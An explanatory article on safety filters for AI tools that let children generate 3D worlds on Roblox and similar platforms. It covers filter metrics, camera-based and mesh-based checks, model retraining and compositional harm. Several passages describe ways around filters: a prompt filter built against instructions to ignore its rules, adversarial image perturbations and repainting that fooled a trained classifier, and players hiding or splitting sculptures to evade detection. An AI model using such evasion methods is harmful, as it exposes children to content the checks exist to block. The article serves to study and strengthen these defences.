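# Safety filters for AI tools that let children build interactive 3D worlds

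## Tools that turn a child's prompt into a playable world

Safety filters for AI world-building tools restrict what people can generate with software that turns typed requests into 3D objects, scenes or whole games, and who can then see the results. Online platforms have screened chat messages, pictures and videos for many years. The output of these newer tools is harder to screen because people can enter it as avatars (the figures that represent them on screen), walk around, trigger events and meet one another. Some of the tools admit children, and in July 2026 Roblox opened one to nine-year-olds.

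Roblox is an online platform where users make games and play each other's. It had 138 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Roblox shares fall as it beats billings guidance but growth stalls* (2026). A year earlier it had 151.5 million, of whom 67% were older than 13 according to Game World Observer, so about 50 million were 13 or younger. Until recently, anyone who wanted to make a Roblox game had to learn Roblox Studio, a desktop program for modelling and coding, but now typing a sentence on a phone can be enough.

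### From a request to a running game

When Roblox announced Build, a tool that generates games from prompts, it gave the example of a request for a "cozy adventure game" in a dense forest with obstacles. If a ten-year-old types that request, a filter that checks it before the software generates anything can examine only the words.

If the request passes, AI models produce the parts of the world. The trees, rocks and creatures are meshes. A mesh is the surface of a 3D object, stored as connected triangles, usually with an image (a texture) laid over it to give bark its colour or a sign its lettering. The software also needs a layout, which describes each object's size and position with a bounding box, an invisible box drawn around the object. Short programs called scripts make a bridge collapse or a creature give chase, and the world also includes sound. Even a simple scene mixes several kinds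 of material. In an earlier announcement, Roblox described a scene of an avatar on a motorcycle by a racetrack, with trees made of two meshes, a motorcycle made of one dense mesh, buildings put together from Roblox's stock parts, and an avatar with a more complicated body than any of them.

A scene is everything present in a virtual place at one moment: objects, avatars, text, lighting and running scripts. An output filter checks what the models produced before anyone sees it, or before anyone other than the child who made it does. It might check each part as it appears, the finished game, or both.

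The child then tries the game, asks for changes and publishes it. Roblox runs each game as many separate copies, called server instances, each with a limited number of players. A popular game has thousands of instances running at once. They start out the same but diverge once players join. For example, a bridge may have fallen in one instance, leaving six strangers standing in the river, while nobody in another has reached it yet.

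### Roblox's tools, from single objects to whole games

Cube 3D came first, in March 2025, and makes one object at a time from a phrase such as "orange safety cone". It works like a language model, which writes by predicting the next token, a small unit of text. Roblox devised tokens for shapes, matched them to text prompts and trained Cube to predict one shape token after another until the object is complete. Other leading generators at the time reconstructed objects from images, while Roblox trained Cube directly on 3D data. Roblox compared the difference to a real racetrack versus a film set made of flat fronts. Because the object has a back as well as a front, a filter can't check all of it from a single picture.

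A developer can call Cube from the AI assistant in Studio while building a game, or switch it on inside the game so that players can type what they want and watch it appear. In the second case, the developer doesn't see most of the objects in advance. Outlook Respawn's *Cube 3D Powers Roblox's New 4D Interactive Object Tools* (2026) reported that users had made 1.8 million assets with Cube by February 2026. Roblox also released an open-source version of the model. Anyone can run or retrain that version on their own computer, where any checks Roblox places on prompts don't apply.

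In February 2026 Roblox added what it calls 4D generation, in which the fourth dimension is behaviour. Before that, a car made with Cube was a single piece that could not steer. The 4D system starts from a schema, a set of rules for dividing a kind of object into working parts. The two schemas at launch were Car-5, which requires five separate meshes (a body and four named wheels), and Body-1, which covers any object made of a single mesh. After the system generates the shapes, it fits ready-made scripts to their dimensions, so that the wheels turn properly on both long and short cars. Roblox eventually wants the system to accept any schema.

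Players of one early test game, *Wish Master*, generated more than 160,000 objects this way, including planes and dragons that fly. The game's developer said that players often asked for things that did not exist, or phrased their wishes in ways the team had not foreseen. Players who used 4D generation spent 64% more time in the game on average, though this may be because keen players are more likely to try new features.

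A related tool makes objects that can change after approval. Roblox (2026) announced procedural models in April 2026 and had released them by July. Code builds these models from adjustable settings, such as the number of shelves in a bookcase or chairs around a table. Someone who reviews a model at one setting sees only one of the many objects it can become.

Build, a tool in the Roblox phone app that needs no coding, went into public testing in New Zealand on 28 July 2026. The user describes a game, and Build generates its rules, characters, environment, visual style, sound and achievements. Each further message, such as "make the coins bigger", is a new instruction. The creator must be at least nine and must have completed an age check, which estimates or proves their age by face scan or document. According to Roblox's *Create games with Build*, the creator can send a private link to up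 to ten friends before publishing, and those friends must also be nine or older. The creator then publishes the game with one tap. It goes through "a quick safety check", with no approval process or wait, and is available by default to players aged 16 and over. The creator can keep changing the game by chat while it is live.

Despite the forest example, it is unclear whether Build can make 3D worlds yet. *Create games with Build* says it is limited for now to 2D and "2.5D" games (roughly, games with 3D-looking scenery and movement along a flat path), with 3D to come. Roblox's help page, *Creating with Build*, says it makes both 2D and 3D games. A child who asks for a forest today may well get a side-scroller with trees instead of a 3D world. Both sources say that simple formats turn out best, such as clicker games, in which the player taps to earn and buy upgrades.

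The more ambitious tool is a generator for complete 3D scenes, which Roblox described in July as "coming soon". Сизов (2026), in *Roblox спрощує створення ігор за допомогою штучного інтелекту*, reported in September that it would reach both Build and Studio later in the year. Igromania's Russian news item *Создавать игры в Roblox станет проще с ИИ-инструментами* (2026) reported in late November that Roblox had begun beta testing the tool, called Scene Generation, in Studio. It takes a text description or a picture and returns a location with models, textures and terrain, usually in two to three minutes. Users can edit the result, or generate rooms, buildings and open ground separately and join them into one world. The Igromania item mentions only Studio, so the generator appears not to have reached Build, the phone tool that nine-year-olds use.

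### How much people make with them

*A massive AI experiment is playing out in video games* (Olson, 2026) reported on 21 November that more than 500,000 people had tried Build and had published over 70,000 games. Mobilegamer.biz had given the same numbers on 30 October, from a letter to Roblox's shareholders. Build was then open in New Zealand, Singapore, Serbia and Thailand, and only one of these countries had access for the first weeks. The numbers amount to about one published game for every seven people who tried the tool, though some people will have published several, and about 750 new games a day since the launch.

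Build accounts for a small part of the AI-made material on Roblox. In October 2026, more than 80% of the platform's top 100 games by hours played had been made using AI, and one game made almost entirely with AI had entered the top ten by simultaneous players, according to company results reported in *Roblox says more than 80% of its top 100 games used AI* (Takahashi, 2026). Daily uploads of assets had tripled in a month, according to the letter to shareholders.

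Takahashi also reported that daily use of Roblox's MCP Server, which lets outside AI assistants such as Anthropic's Claude work directly in Studio, had grown nearly fivefold since the second quarter. Creators who use it type their requests into another company's product, so the requests may never pass through Roblox's prompt filter. In that case, Roblox can check only the output.

### Comparable tools and their age limits

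Age limits vary on other platforms. Epic Games lets children under 13 play *Fortnite* on restricted accounts until a parent consents, and the game's editor lets creators publish their own "islands" for others to play. *Minecraft*, Microsoft's block-building game, where players build mostly by hand, has no fixed minimum age, but Microsoft asks for a parent's consent to a young child's account. Meta opened Horizon Worlds, its network of user-made virtual places, to teenagers from 13 in the United States and Canada in April 2023. It was previously for adults only.

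Unlike the other tools in this section, Google's Project Genie is a world model. It generates the picture moment by moment in response to what the player does, and it stores no meshes or scripts. A filter therefore has no list of objects to inspect and can only check what appears on screen. *Roblox launches new AI game creation tools and promises full scene generation*, a news report from early 2026, describes Genie as an experimental system that makes short, interactive 3D environments from text. Google restricted it at launch to subscribers aged 18 and over, but the approach may soon reach children, because Roblox is researching something similar under the name "real-time dreaming".

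### Why a world is harder to filter than a picture

Text and image filters examine fixed content, so the user sees exactly what was examined. In a playable world, what the user sees can differ from what the filter checked.

The simplest reason is that players can change their viewpoint. They can look at a statue from behind, from underneath or from a rooftop, and a row of hedges that means nothing at ground level may form a symbol from above. A filter that checks pictures of the world therefore depends on where the camera is placed, and it can miss anything out of frame.

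A world also changes as night falls, scripts run, or the creator of a Build game alters it while people are playing. Much of the change depends on the players. For example, a door may stay closed, hiding what is behind it, until somebody pulls a lever. The number of possible states grows very quickly with the number of objects. A room with twenty objects that can each be on or off has 2^20 arrangements, a little over a million, which is more than any reviewer will look at.

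Finally, each Build game has a single creator, who cannot share editing. On the wider platform, a game made in Studio may combine a team's work, models from a shared library and, if the developer has enabled generation, objects that players generated seconds earlier. The scene also includes the players' avatars and chat. Parts that each pass review can be harmful in combination, even if no contributor intended or saw the result. This is called compositional harm.

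### What the filters look for

All Build games must follow Roblox's Community Standards and its Restricted Content Policy. Platform rules that protect children generally cover sexual content, hate symbols, graphic violence, the encouragement of self-harm, and extremist re-enactment (a playable version of a real attack or atrocity). These harms take different forms in a 3D world. A hate symbol can be a texture on a single wall. Sexual content may come from how two ordinary avatars move. A re-enactment may consist of only a recognisable building, a crowd and a task for the player, with no forbidden object in the scene.

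Tools can refuse prompts for reasons other than safety. Roblox notes that Build also rejects requests for characters and brands that belong to others, and that what it will make depends on the age set on the account. The number of blocked prompts is therefore a poor measure of how much harm a filter has stopped.

Three measures work better, and an example with invented numbers shows how they differ. Suppose children generate 10,000 scenes, of which 100 are harmful. A filter flags 80 of the harmful scenes and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones.

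Recall is the share of harmful scenes that the filter catches, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless scenes that it flags, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged scenes that are harmful, here 80 out of 278, or about 29%.

The last figure follows from the base rate, the share of checked items that are harmful. Harmless scenes outnumber harmful ones here by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging even 2% of the harmless scenes produces more than twice as many false alarms as correct flags. A company that blocks every flagged scene will block harmless scenes made by 198 children and still let 20 harmful scenes through. If it loosens the filter to reduce false alarms, it will let more harmful scenes through.

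## Checking the prompt and the single 3D object

The easiest case for a filter is a request for one object, such as a wizard's hat. A prompt filter can check the request, and an output filter can check the finished object. Researchers have tested several versions of both, but rarely with children and mostly on weapons and gore.

### Checking the words

*Empowering Children to Create AI-Enabled Augmented Reality Experiences* (Zhang, Mak and colleagues, 2025) includes the complete instructions for a prompt filter made for children. The filter is part of Capybara, a phone and tablet app in which children program a cartoon animal that appears, through the camera, to stand in the room with them. Twenty children aged 7 to 16 tried the app, eleven in the United States and nine in Argentina.

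A child holds down a microphone button and describes a character or an accessory. The device turns the speech into text, and the app sends it to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, with instructions to act as a content moderator. Gemini returns a verdict and a short reason worded for a five-year-old. If Gemini classifies the object as unsuitable, the app prompts the child to try again. Otherwise, the app passes the description to Meshy, a commercial text-to-3D service, which usually returned the object within five minutes.

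The instructions ban anything violent, sexual, racist, mean or disturbing, and anything else that would not appear in a film rated G, the American rating for all ages. The ban extends to toy and fake weapons. The instructions also cover attempts to get around the ban by using innocent words with a hidden offensive meaning or by telling the model to ignore its instructions.

Gemini flagged none of the children's prompts, so the study can't show what share of harmful requests the filter would catch or how many harmless ones it would refuse. The filter had little to catch, because each session lasted about 90 minutes with researchers in the room, and parents too if they wished, and the children asked for things like a clown wig and a baseball hat. Zhang and colleagues warn that language models can be poor at catching what they should, and they suggest involving teachers in moderation.

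The ban on toy weapons would cause trouble in many games, since a child making a pirate adventure could not have a cutlass. GenSAGA-3D, a dataset posted in 2026 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, takes genre into account. It sorts 9,307 game objects into four safety tiers, and 2,617 of them (28%) are in a tier for things that look potentially harmful but suit their genre, such as a longsword in a fantasy game. Its makers assigned the tiers by rule, from the genre and type of object, and nobody has yet checked them by eye. Considering genre is still sensible, but a prompt filter can do so only if it receives a description of the game along with the request.

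Even an accurate prompt filter can't control what the model adds. One child in the Capybara study asked for a second capybara and got an animal with a tail and "really, really big teeth". A developer who tried Roblox's Cube at its launch complained that, within 15 prompts, it had answered an unrelated request with a squashed Sonic the Hedgehog. Both mistakes are harmless, but a model can add something harmful to an innocent request in the same way. Zhang and colleagues describe no check on the finished object.

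### Taking pictures from many sides

Companies already have image classifiers, so an obvious way to check a 3D object is to turn it into pictures. The software places virtual cameras around the object, renders a picture from each and classifies it. A cautious filter blocks the object if any picture looks harmful.

A filter needs many cameras to reliably catch content that is legible from only a few directions. Suppose a user generates a heap of twisted metal in which a slur is legible from 5% of directions. One randomly placed camera has a 95% chance of missing it. Twelve all miss it with probability 0.95^12, or 54%, so they find it only 46% of the time. The probability that n cameras find it is 1 − 0.95^n. For this to reach 95%, n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(0.95), or 58.4, so the filter needs 59 cameras.

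GenSAGA-3D includes 18 pictures of each object, taken from cameras spaced evenly over a sphere, which helps. If the slur is legible from 5% of directions, 18 random views would find it 60% of the time. Twelve evenly spaced cameras would find it just as often if those directions form one round patch, because no two cameras can fall inside the same patch and each adds its full 5%. Guaranteeing a find takes more than 20 cameras, because 20 round patches of that size can't cover a sphere without overlapping.

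These figures assume that the classifier recognises the slur whenever a camera has it in view. If it recognises the slur in only 80% of legible pictures, the chance that a random camera catches it drops from 5% to 4%. Twelve cameras then catch it 39% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it requires 74 cameras.

More cameras also mean more false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless picture in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent, checking 59 pictures of each object would block 5.7% of harmless objects. The real figure would probably be lower, because neighbouring views look alike and tend to produce the same mistake.

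Cameras placed outside an object can't show what is inside it, however many there are. If a child generates a hut with inappropriate writing on its inner walls, the writing won't appear in any outside view, but players can walk in and read it.

### A test on dangerous shapes

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generation and Mitigation of Harmful Geometry in Image-to-3D Models*, tested filters at each stage from the request to the finished shape. They used generators that take a picture instead of a sentence, as some of Roblox's newer tools can. The only related work they knew of was *Safety Assessment of 3D Generation Models in AR/VR Applications* by Tang, Ma and colleagues (2025), which adapted harmful prompts from image generators to study the risks of text-to-3D models.

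Liu and colleagues were concerned with 3D printing, so they chose objects that could hurt someone, help with a crime or pass for a real gun once printed in plastic. The risks are different in a game, where a virtual knuckleduster injures nobody and a toy sword may be fine. The study also left out sexual content and hate symbols, which matter far more on a children's platform. Its results are useful mainly as a measure of how well filters can tell shapes apart.

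The researchers began with 114 images of knuckledusters, spikes, gun parts, keys, card skimmers and guns, including toy and science-fiction guns. They then added altered versions, which brought the total to 1,057:

- 456 showed the objects from four other viewpoints: above, below, the side and a 45-degree angle.
- 405 were blurred, grainy or partly blacked out.
- 82 were disguised. An image model had repainted the object as, for example, glazed ceramic or toy plastic while keeping its outline.

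They gave the images to six generators, four open and two commercial. Two AI models that can interpret pictures then scored each 3D result from 1 to 5 for how much of the dangerous shape it preserved. A score of 3 meant the overall shape and proportions were right but the fine details were smoothed over. The generators' average scores on the unaltered images ranged from 3.12 to 3.66, using the higher of the two scores for each object. Five people also rated 240 of the objects, and their ratings agreed moderately well with the models'. The researchers also printed ten of the highest-scoring objects and confirmed that several were usable or could serve as templates for metal copies.

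Awkward camera angles gave little protection. Images taken from below scored 3.35 on average, against 3.65 for those taken at 45 degrees, because the generators filled in the parts the images did not show. This is a problem for any filter that checks the input image, since the image may not show the dangerous part of the generated object.

The commercial services flagged three requests, or 0.28%. All three refusals came from VAST and involved a grainy knuckleduster and blurred keys. VAST had accepted the clean versions of the same images, so the refusals look accidental. The low rate may partly reflect policy rather than failed detection, since a service that allows models of guns has no reason to flag them. Liu and colleagues reported their findings to both companies in January 2026 and had not received a response when they submitted the paper.

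They also tested four ready-made image filters on 2,135 images, 759 of them harmful. The harmless images included hard negatives, which closely resemble harmful ones, such as toy guns or rings with several holes that look like knuckledusters. Finally, they trained SigLIP2, a general image model, on the study's own categories.

| Image filter | Recall | False-positive rate on hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
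| Q16 | 27.3% | 20.1% |
| SD Filter | 3.9% | 6.7% |
| MultiHeaded | 1.3% | 5.9% |
| NSFW Detector | 0% | 0% |
| SigLIP2, after training | 87.0% | 7.4% |

The ready-made filters were built to find things like nudity, so it isn't surprising that they missed keys and gun parts. SD Filter and MultiHeaded even flagged the harmless lookalikes more often than the dangerous objects. NSFW Detector flagged nothing and was still 64% accurate, because about that share of the test images were harmless. A company that advertises only its filter's accuracy could therefore have a filter that never blocks anything.

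Training made a large difference, and a platform could presumably train a filter to detect hate symbols too if it collected enough examples. Small changes to an image could still fool the trained filter. When Liu and colleagues altered images without changing any pixel by more than about 3% of its range, the filter's success rate on keys, gun parts and similar components fell from about 90% to 70%. Repainting helped realistic guns get past the filter but helped knuckledusters much less, because their shape identifies them.

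### Classifying the shape directly

A filter can also classify the mesh itself instead of pictures of it. This method needs no cameras, and it can check the inside of a hut as easily as the outside. Liu and colleagues compared six ways to turn a mesh into numbers that a classifier can use.

The simplest was a short list of measurements, such as surface area, volume and the dimensions of the bounding box. Another, called D2, dates from 2002. It picks 1,024 random points on the surface, measures the distance between every pair and sorts the distances into a histogram with 64 bars. A ball and a rod produce very different histograms, and rotating either object doesn't change its histogram.

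The other four used neural networks. PointNet takes the coordinates of 4,096 surface points, and MeshCNN takes the edges of the mesh's triangles. The last two used the compact codes that two of the generators, Hunyuan3D-2 and TripoSG, use to represent shapes internally.

The researchers trained and tested the classifiers on 500 harmful objects from the generators, 200 hard negatives and 800 ordinary objects. They report F1 scores of 0.7 to 0.8. F1 combines precision and recall, and reaches 1 only when both are perfect. TripoSG's codes gave the best results overall, but that classifier cleared only 67.3% of the hard negatives and wrongly flagged the rest. D2, a histogram of distances, cleared 87.6%.

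None of these methods can fully solve the problem, because an object's shape often isn't enough to classify it. A toy pistol and a real one may differ only in colour or in an orange tip, and a classifier that receives only geometry can't detect either. This gap is more serious on a children's platform. If someone generates a poster with a hate symbol, the mesh is a flat rectangle and the symbol is entirely in the texture. A platform that classifies meshes would still need to check the textures or rendered images of the object.

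### Changing what the model can make

Developers can also try to prevent the model from generating harmful objects. Liu and colleagues retrained Hunyuan3D-2 to produce a plain cube whenever it received a picture of a dangerous object. They rendered 200 harmful 3D models from 24 angles each and paired all 4,800 pictures with the cube. They also used 6,000 pictures of 250 harmless objects, which were meant to preserve the model's other abilities.

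After 2,500 training steps, the model made far fewer dangerous shapes but was also very bad at ordinary ones. Its quality recovered with more training and settled between 10,000 and 15,000 steps. Disguised images continued to get through more often than plain ones.

The method failed on the Trellis generators, which build a rough structure first and then add detail. Retraining the detail stage had no effect, and retraining the structure stage broke harmless objects into fragments. The researchers found no setting that made Trellis safer without ruining it.

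*STAGE* (2026) removes a chosen concept from 3D generators that work from text by calculating changes to the model directly, without retraining. Earlier methods were designed for image generators, where a single edit has to cover both shape and surface. 3D generators handle geometry and texture in separate stages, and *STAGE* accounts for which stage an edit affects. It scored 66.7 on a composite measure that its developers devised, against 53.2 for the best method adapted from images. The composite combines physical and semantic measures, so it can't be read as the share of harmful objects prevented.

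Changing the model itself could matter most for open models, because the changes remain when someone downloads the model, although a determined user could train a removed concept back in. GenSAGA-3D suggests that the open version of Cube has little protection of this kind. The GenSAGA-3D team generated at least part of the dataset with that version and classes 1,111 of the objects as adversarial, meaning explicitly harmful or provocative. But the label comes from the prompt's category, so some of the meshes may be shapeless and harmless.

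### Steering an edit as it happens

Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *3DEditSafe*, studied a related task, editing existing 3D scenes from text requests. Their scenes are made of Gaussian splats, clouds of soft coloured blobs, rather than meshes. The editing program EditSplat renders the scene from many viewpoints, uses an image model to alter each picture to match the request, and then adjusts the blobs until the scene looks like the altered pictures. If the request is for a bloodied face, traces of blood in separate pictures can merge into a consistent 3D wound.

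3DEditSafe intervenes while the blobs are changing. It relies on CLIP, a model that represents pictures and phrases as lists of numbers, or vectors, so that software can measure how closely they match. The process has four main steps:

1. A risk score decides whether to switch the protection on. The score is 0.75 times the prompt's similarity to the nearest unsafe concept, plus a bonus for listed keywords, and the threshold is 0.30. A prompt with no listed keyword therefore needs a similarity of at least 0.40. (This step uses the image model's own text encoder instead of CLIP.)
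2. The system works out a safer target for the edit. If E is the prompt's vector and u is the vector of the closest unsafe concept, the target is E − α(E·u)u, rescaled to length 1. With α = 1, this removes exactly the part of the request that points towards the unsafe concept. The researchers used 1.35, which pushes the target slightly the other way.
3. Before the blobs change, the system compares the altered pictures with the originals and fades out strongly red, saturated or heavily altered patches.
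4. As the blobs change, the system renders the scene and finds each picture's similarity to the nearest unsafe concept. Anything above 0.16 adds a penalty, which pushes the scene away from the concept. A weaker term pulls it towards the safer target.

The user doesn't get a refusal. The system keeps the original request and tries to produce a tamer version of it.

Meng and colleagues compared 3DEditSafe with unprotected EditSplat and with a version that applied safety guidance only to the 2D pictures. They used 30 pairs of prompts and scenes, drawn from 10 scenes. Twenty of the prompts asked for gore, injury or horror, and ten were harmless. They counted a view as unsafe if its CLIP similarity to an unsafe concept passed a fixed threshold, and a scene as unsafe if any of its views was unsafe.

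| Method | Unsafe views | Scenes with an unsafe view |
|---|---|---|
| EditSplat, no protection | 34.7% | 72.2% |
| Guidance on 2D pictures only | 35.3% | 75.6% |
| 3DEditSafe | 19.0% | 38.9% |

Applying guidance only to the pictures made no difference on average. 3DEditSafe nearly halved both rates, but almost 40% of the gory requests still produced a scene with at least one unsafe view.

The results for a stone horse are similar to the earlier slur example. With 3DEditSafe, an average of 1.6% of the horse's views were unsafe across three prompts, and one of the three scenes still counted as unsafe. All the unsafe views must have been in that scene, where they made up about 5% of its views. Twelve random camera views would have included an unsafe one less than half the time.

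The safer scenes also tended to look worse. Meng and colleagues report visible flaws and lower fidelity in some of them, and the score for visual flaws rose slightly for five of the six objects that received unsafe prompts. Similarity to the prompt fell from 0.266 to 0.233, though this is partly intended when the prompt asks for gore. They give no results for the ten harmless prompts, so how the protection affects ordinary users is unknown. That would depend largely on how often the risk score switches it on by mistake.

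Even the improvement warrants caution. 3DEditSafe uses CLIP similarity to steer the scene, and the researchers also used it to judge the result, so some of the gain may come from improving the CLIP score without making the scene look safer to a person. The measure also missed obvious cases. It counted no unsafe views for the unprotected edits of a man's face, yet the paper uses one of those edits, a face covered in blood, to illustrate the problem. The researchers tested most objects with only three unsafe prompts. The step that fades red patches is plainly aimed at blood and would do little about a hate symbol.

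### Using several checks together

Each check misses different things, so a platform can run them in sequence. Liu and colleagues combined their trained image filter, the retrained Hunyuan3D-2 and the classifier based on TripoSG's codes, and tested the sequence on a mix of plain, disguised and deliberately altered images.

The image filter alone let through about 30% of the harmful shapes and blocked about 4% of harmless requests. Adding the retrained model reduced the share of harmful shapes let through to below 5% but raised the false-positive rate to about 11%. Adding the shape classifier as well reduced that share to less than 1%, with an overall false-positive rate of 11%. On Trellis, where retraining didn't work, the image filter and shape classifier together let through about 6% of the harmful shapes.

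Blocking one harmless request in nine would be a serious problem on a platform for children. If one request in a thousand were harmful, the full sequence would block about 110 harmless requests for every harmful one it stopped. A child whose dragon disappears without explanation may reword the request and try again, which makes real attempts to get round the filter harder to spot.

Retries also weaken the checks. If a filter catches 90% of harmful objects and a user generates ten variations, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, assuming the filter treats each attempt independently. A filter's recall on single objects can therefore be much higher than its chance of stopping a persistent user.

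### What Roblox has disclosed about Cube

According to Roblox's *[Beta] Cube 3D Generation Tools and APIs for Creators*, the post that launched Cube, the company's AI safety systems "proactively" moderate all the model's 3D output for compliance with the Community Standards. Roblox also described separate output filters that make copies of copyrighted work less likely. The squashed Sonic appeared in the replies to that post.

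Roblox's statement describes how much the company checks, but not how well the checks work. The company didn't say whether its systems classify rendered pictures, meshes, textures or some combination, or how many viewpoints they use. It didn't give recall, a false-positive rate or the threshold for blocking an object. It also left unclear whether the check always finishes before the player sees the result. Roblox's description would fit a system like Q16, which caught 27% of harmful items, or one like the full sequence in Liu and colleagues' study, which caught more than 99%.

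Roblox's rules on responsibility suggest that it expects some bad objects to get through. When players generate objects inside a game, the developer is not responsible for output that breaks the rules if the developer hasn't tried to cause it and shows each object only to the player who made it. Creators who generate objects with the assistant in Studio remain responsible for whatever they use.

During the beta, Roblox limited each game to five generations a minute, which it attributed to the early stage of the release and planned to adjust. The limit would have only slightly slowed anyone testing the filter, since ten attempts would take two minutes if nobody else in the game was generating objects. A check on Cube's output covered each object alone, not what players built by combining them.

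## How approved parts combine into a harmful whole

A black suit, an armband and a moustache each comply with Roblox's rules for avatars. A player who puts on all three can look like Adolf Hitler, which breaks the rules. Better checks of individual items would not have caught this, because each item is acceptable on its own. Roblox's *Safety Snapshot* (2026) used this example to explain why the company had started checking complete outfits as well as the items in them.

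### A formal definition

*When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem for image generators, which can turn a request for two harmless things into an offensive picture. The definition needs only a small change to cover 3D scenes.

Let v₁, …, vₙ be the parts of a scene. Let A be the way a person or an AI model puts them together, including their positions, sizes, timing and scripts. F is the verdict of an ideal judge who applies the platform's policy as a sensible person would. A scene is a case of compositional harm when:

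F(vᵢ) = safe for every part vᵢ, but F(A(v₁, …, vₙ)) = unsafe.

If a filter overlooks a slur on a poster, the poster itself is unsafe, and a better filter could catch it. But safe parts can also be arranged into something harmful. The same bricks can make a castle or an obscene sculpture, so a list of parts isn't enough to determine whether the whole is safe.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues add the condition that a picture counts only if every requested thing appears in it and the harm comes from the relation between those things. Otherwise, a model that failed to draw one of the two things would look safe, and a picture that was offensive for an unrelated reason would count. The same applies to a 3D scene. If a generator adds a severed hand to a picnic, the hand is harmful by itself, so a check of single objects could find it.

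### Why checking each part fails

Suppose a filter always judges each part of a scene correctly, and approves the scene whenever it approves every part. In a case of compositional harm, every part is safe, so the filter approves the harmful scene. Its recall on these cases is therefore zero.

A real filter makes mistakes, so it would block some harmful scenes made of harmless parts by luck. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless parts, its mistakes are independent, and each scene has 50 parts, it will flag at least one part in 1 − 0.99^50, or 39%, of these scenes and block them. But it will also block 39% of harmless scenes made from the same kinds of parts, so a flag doesn't help distinguish harmful scenes from harmless ones.

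Checking parts is still useful because it can reveal something bad inside a large model. In a 2024 post, Roblox described breaking a model of a car into its steering wheel, seats, tyres and code and checking each one. The company added that it also had to judge the combined effect of components that were fine individually.

Checking every pair of parts would help, but it would still miss harms that need three parts. A suit with a moustache is harmless, and so is a suit with an armband, but all three together can be harmful. Zhang, Liang and colleagues give examples that need three or four everyday things. A filter that checks every group of up to k parts misses every harm that appears only when k + 1 parts are combined.

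A platform could instead ban one of the parts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million players wear the black suit on a given day and 50 of them use it to imitate Hitler. A ban stops those 50 outfits but also takes the suit away from 999,950 other players, some of whom are dressed for a wedding or a spy game. Those 50 players can still switch to a dark blue suit. Zhang, Liang and colleagues found a similar side effect when they tried to make an image model forget concepts that were harmful in combination. All nine methods made the model worse at drawing unrelated things.

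Roblox judges some parts without regard to the game they appear in. According to Roblox's *Content maturity and compliance*, the company may remove uploaded images and meshes that show realistic violence or blood, whatever the game's maturity label. This rule can block a part that would be acceptable in its game, but it doesn't cover an armband, which shows neither violence nor blood.

### Why nobody can review the combinations in advance

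A list of banned combinations would leave the suit available for weddings, but there are too many combinations to search for the harmful ones. A catalogue of 1,000 approved items contains 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs and 1,000 × 999 × 998 / 6 = 166,167,000 triples. A reviewer working nonstop and spending ten seconds on each would need 58 days for the pairs and almost 53 years for the triples. Software works faster, but Roblox's store for creators already had millions of items in 2024, and just one million items make about 500 billion pairs.

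These figures cover only which items appear together, not where they are. An 8-by-8 grid is only just big enough to draw a clear letter, but if each square can be either filled with one approved block or left empty, the grid allows 2^64 patterns, or about 18 billion billion. A computer that checked a billion patterns a second would need more than 580 years to check them all.

Nearly all of these patterns look like noise, but a list of only the bad ones would still be enormous. A symbol five blocks wide and five high fits on the grid in 16 positions. In each position, the other 39 squares can be filled or empty in about 550 billion ways, many of which leave the symbol legible.

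The list would also go out of date. Zhang, Liang and colleagues point out that a new meme or a change in the news can make a harmless combination offensive.

However, a platform needs to judge only the combinations that people make. Roblox users changed their avatars an average of 274 million times a day in 2025, or about 3,200 times a second. Checking that many changes is demanding but possible for software, and since January 2026 Roblox has scanned the complete avatar after each change.

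### Early cases in children's games

Designers of children's games ran into this problem long before generative AI. In Habitat Chronicles' *The Untold History of Toontown's SpeedChat* (2007), Randy Farmer, who had helped build some of the first virtual worlds, describes advising Disney in the 1990s on a planned online game called HercWorld. Disney's standard was that no child would be harassed, even without knowing it. Somebody suggested letting children build sentences from a short list of safe words. Disney's project manager had already tried this on an earlier product, using only basic grammar and nouns such as cars and animals, and a 14-year-old boy had produced a sexual innuendo within minutes.

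The team working on HercWorld, which Disney never launched, gave up on chat. A designer then mentioned that children would be able to push columns and blocks around, and Farmer replied that the children would arrange them into swear words and phone numbers.

Toontown, a later Disney game, let strangers communicate only by choosing complete sentences that Disney had written. This fixed the problem with the word list, because Disney approved exactly what the other child would read. Players could unlock free chat with secret codes, which Disney had expected children to exchange in person. After Disney added houses with movable furniture, players arranged the furniture into numerals to pass on the codes. The chairs and the numerals were harmless in themselves, but the codes allowed open conversation with a stranger, and a picture of the room would not have shown that danger.

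LEGO Universe, an online game that ran from October 2010 to January 2012, had the same problem with shapes. Players built with virtual bricks on their own properties, which other players could visit (SiliconANGLE, 2015). Each brick was harmless, but players could combine them into the shape of a penis, and the LEGO Group wanted a guarantee that no child would ever see one.

The developers tried to write software to detect such sculptures. One developer, Megan Fox, later called the task "utterly impossible at any scale", according to MCV's *Megan Fox reflects on Lego Universe's "dong detection" software*. Players hid the sculptures where the filter couldn't detect them, made them recognisable from only one angle or built them in several parts. The studio ended up sending screenshots of every model to human moderators, who had to approve the model before strangers could see it. GeekDad's *Lego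 Universe* (2010), written at the game's launch, reported that the studio used moderators around the world to cover every time zone, and raised the concern that they would reject harmless models by mistake.

Fox recalled that moderators were the game's largest operating cost. *LEGO Universe*, a 2021 episode of the LEGO Group's podcast, lists the unexpectedly high cost of child safety among the reasons the game closed. It gives more weight to the company's impatience, and also cites weak marketing and the need for a powerful computer.

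Image recognition has improved greatly since 2010, so Fox's verdict on software may no longer hold for a shape in plain view. But all three tricks worked by controlling what the filter received, and even a better classifier needs an image that shows all the pieces from the right angle.

### Ways that parts combine in a 3D world

Players can combine approved clothes into something harmful by wearing them in layers. Roblox gives the example of two shirts, one with letters on the sleeve and the other with letters on the torso, that together spell profanity. A filter that checks each shirt separately has no information about what else the avatar is wearing, which layer is on top or which letters remain visible. Roblox now gives the dressed avatar its own identifier, so that players can report the combination and moderators can review it.

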